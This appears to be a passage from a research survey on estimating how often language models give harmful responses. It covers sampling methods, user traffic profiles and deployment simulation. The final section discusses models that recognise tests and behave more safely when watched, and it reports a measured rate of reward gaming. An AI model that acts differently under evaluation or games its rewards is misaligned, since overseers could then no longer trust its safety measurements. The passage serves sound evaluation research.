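Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings could change the probability that a prompt gets a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. They report accurate forecasts of the highest such probability among unseen prompts, but this was an easy test. The unseen set was only about 2.3 times as large as the measured set, and a random split probably put rewordings of the same requests in both.

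Other methods estimate how common failures are across prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that failures on a large family of mathematics problems were concentrated in a small set of inputs. Its method sampled that set more heavily, corrected for the oversampling, and estimated error rates of 0.1 to 0.01 percent with a relative standard error of about 1 percent. Ordinary random sampling would need about 100 million tests to measure a rate of 0.01 percent that precisely.

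*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of severe results using only the target's responses. The method starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results and generates similar prompts whose results are at least as severe. It repeats this until it reaches the severity level of interest. If each of three steps keeps the worst tenth, the estimated probability of reaching the third level is 0.1³, or 0.1 percent.

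Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 tests to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. But another language model's vocabulary defines the prompt distribution, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They say the results are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but should not be read as failure rates in real use.

### Prompts that users actually send

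Every limit so far applies only to prompts like those in the test. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) distinguishes testing that looks for faults from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. An estimate of reliability needs an operational profile, which describes what users ask for and how often.

The two goals can lead to different priorities. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of them would prevent one failure every 50 years, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

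A team can use the same tests to find failures and, by reweighting the results, to estimate how often users encounter them, but only if it knows how likely the search was to pick each prompt and how often users send it. In most adaptive campaigns, nobody knows these probabilities. Chouldechova and colleagues argue more generally that an attack success rate has a clear meaning only if testers specify the distribution of harmful goals, the attacker's resources and what counts as success.

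More tests cannot make up for prompts the pool leaves out. Suppose 500 random tests from a pool find no failures, but 5 percent of real traffic is of a kind the pool doesn't contain. The upper limit on the failure rate for all traffic is then 5.6 percent, because the model could fail on all of the missing 5 percent. A million clean tests from the same pool would not lower the limit below 5 percent.

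Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Prompts within the benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries, so the benchmarks do not represent ordinary use. They could still resemble real attacks, but Kaur found no large public collection of those.

Developers with access to real conversations can reduce this gap. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method used at OpenAI. They take conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next response. They then compare the failure rate in these responses with the rate after release.

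Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before. Where both could be assessed on types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the tests. The simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were less reliable. For one way of gaming a training reward, it predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated tools and settings differed from the real ones.

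Williams and colleagues would expect to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred at a rate of at least about 0.003 percent. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate requires about 100,000 random conversations with no such misbehaviour and a judge that misses nothing. Their sample also excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files and API use, so a simulation that found no failures would not rule out failures that occur mainly in those settings.

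### Models that recognise a test

OpenAI reports that models have become better at recognising tests, which can distort both their behaviour and the safety measurements. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, a result of no failures partly reflects how recognisable the tests were.

If a model can recognise that it is being tested, this can limit how much evidence any number of tests provides. Suppose an unsafe model has a 30 percent chance of recognising a whole series of campaigns and behaving safely throughout. Even if the campaigns would otherwise always catch an unsafe model and never wrongly flag a safe one, clean results can reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A team that starts with even odds would be left with about a 23 percent probability that the model is unsafe, however many campaigns it ran.

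Kaur makes a more general version of this argument. If a model chooses one strategy when it infers that it is being tested, every result depends on that choice, so many tests together provide less information than the same number of independent tests would. A positive control that does not recognise tests would also make the search look better than it is, because the target might hide failures that the control shows openly.

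Using real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models showed signs of suspecting a test about as often as they did in actual use, and much less often than in traditional evaluations. A red team's prompts are harder to disguise, because a long series of unusual harmful requests looks little like ordinary traffic. The team can at least include a planted-failure model trained to behave safely whenever it recognises a test. If the search misses that model's failures, finding none in the real target is not evidence that the target lacks the same behaviour.
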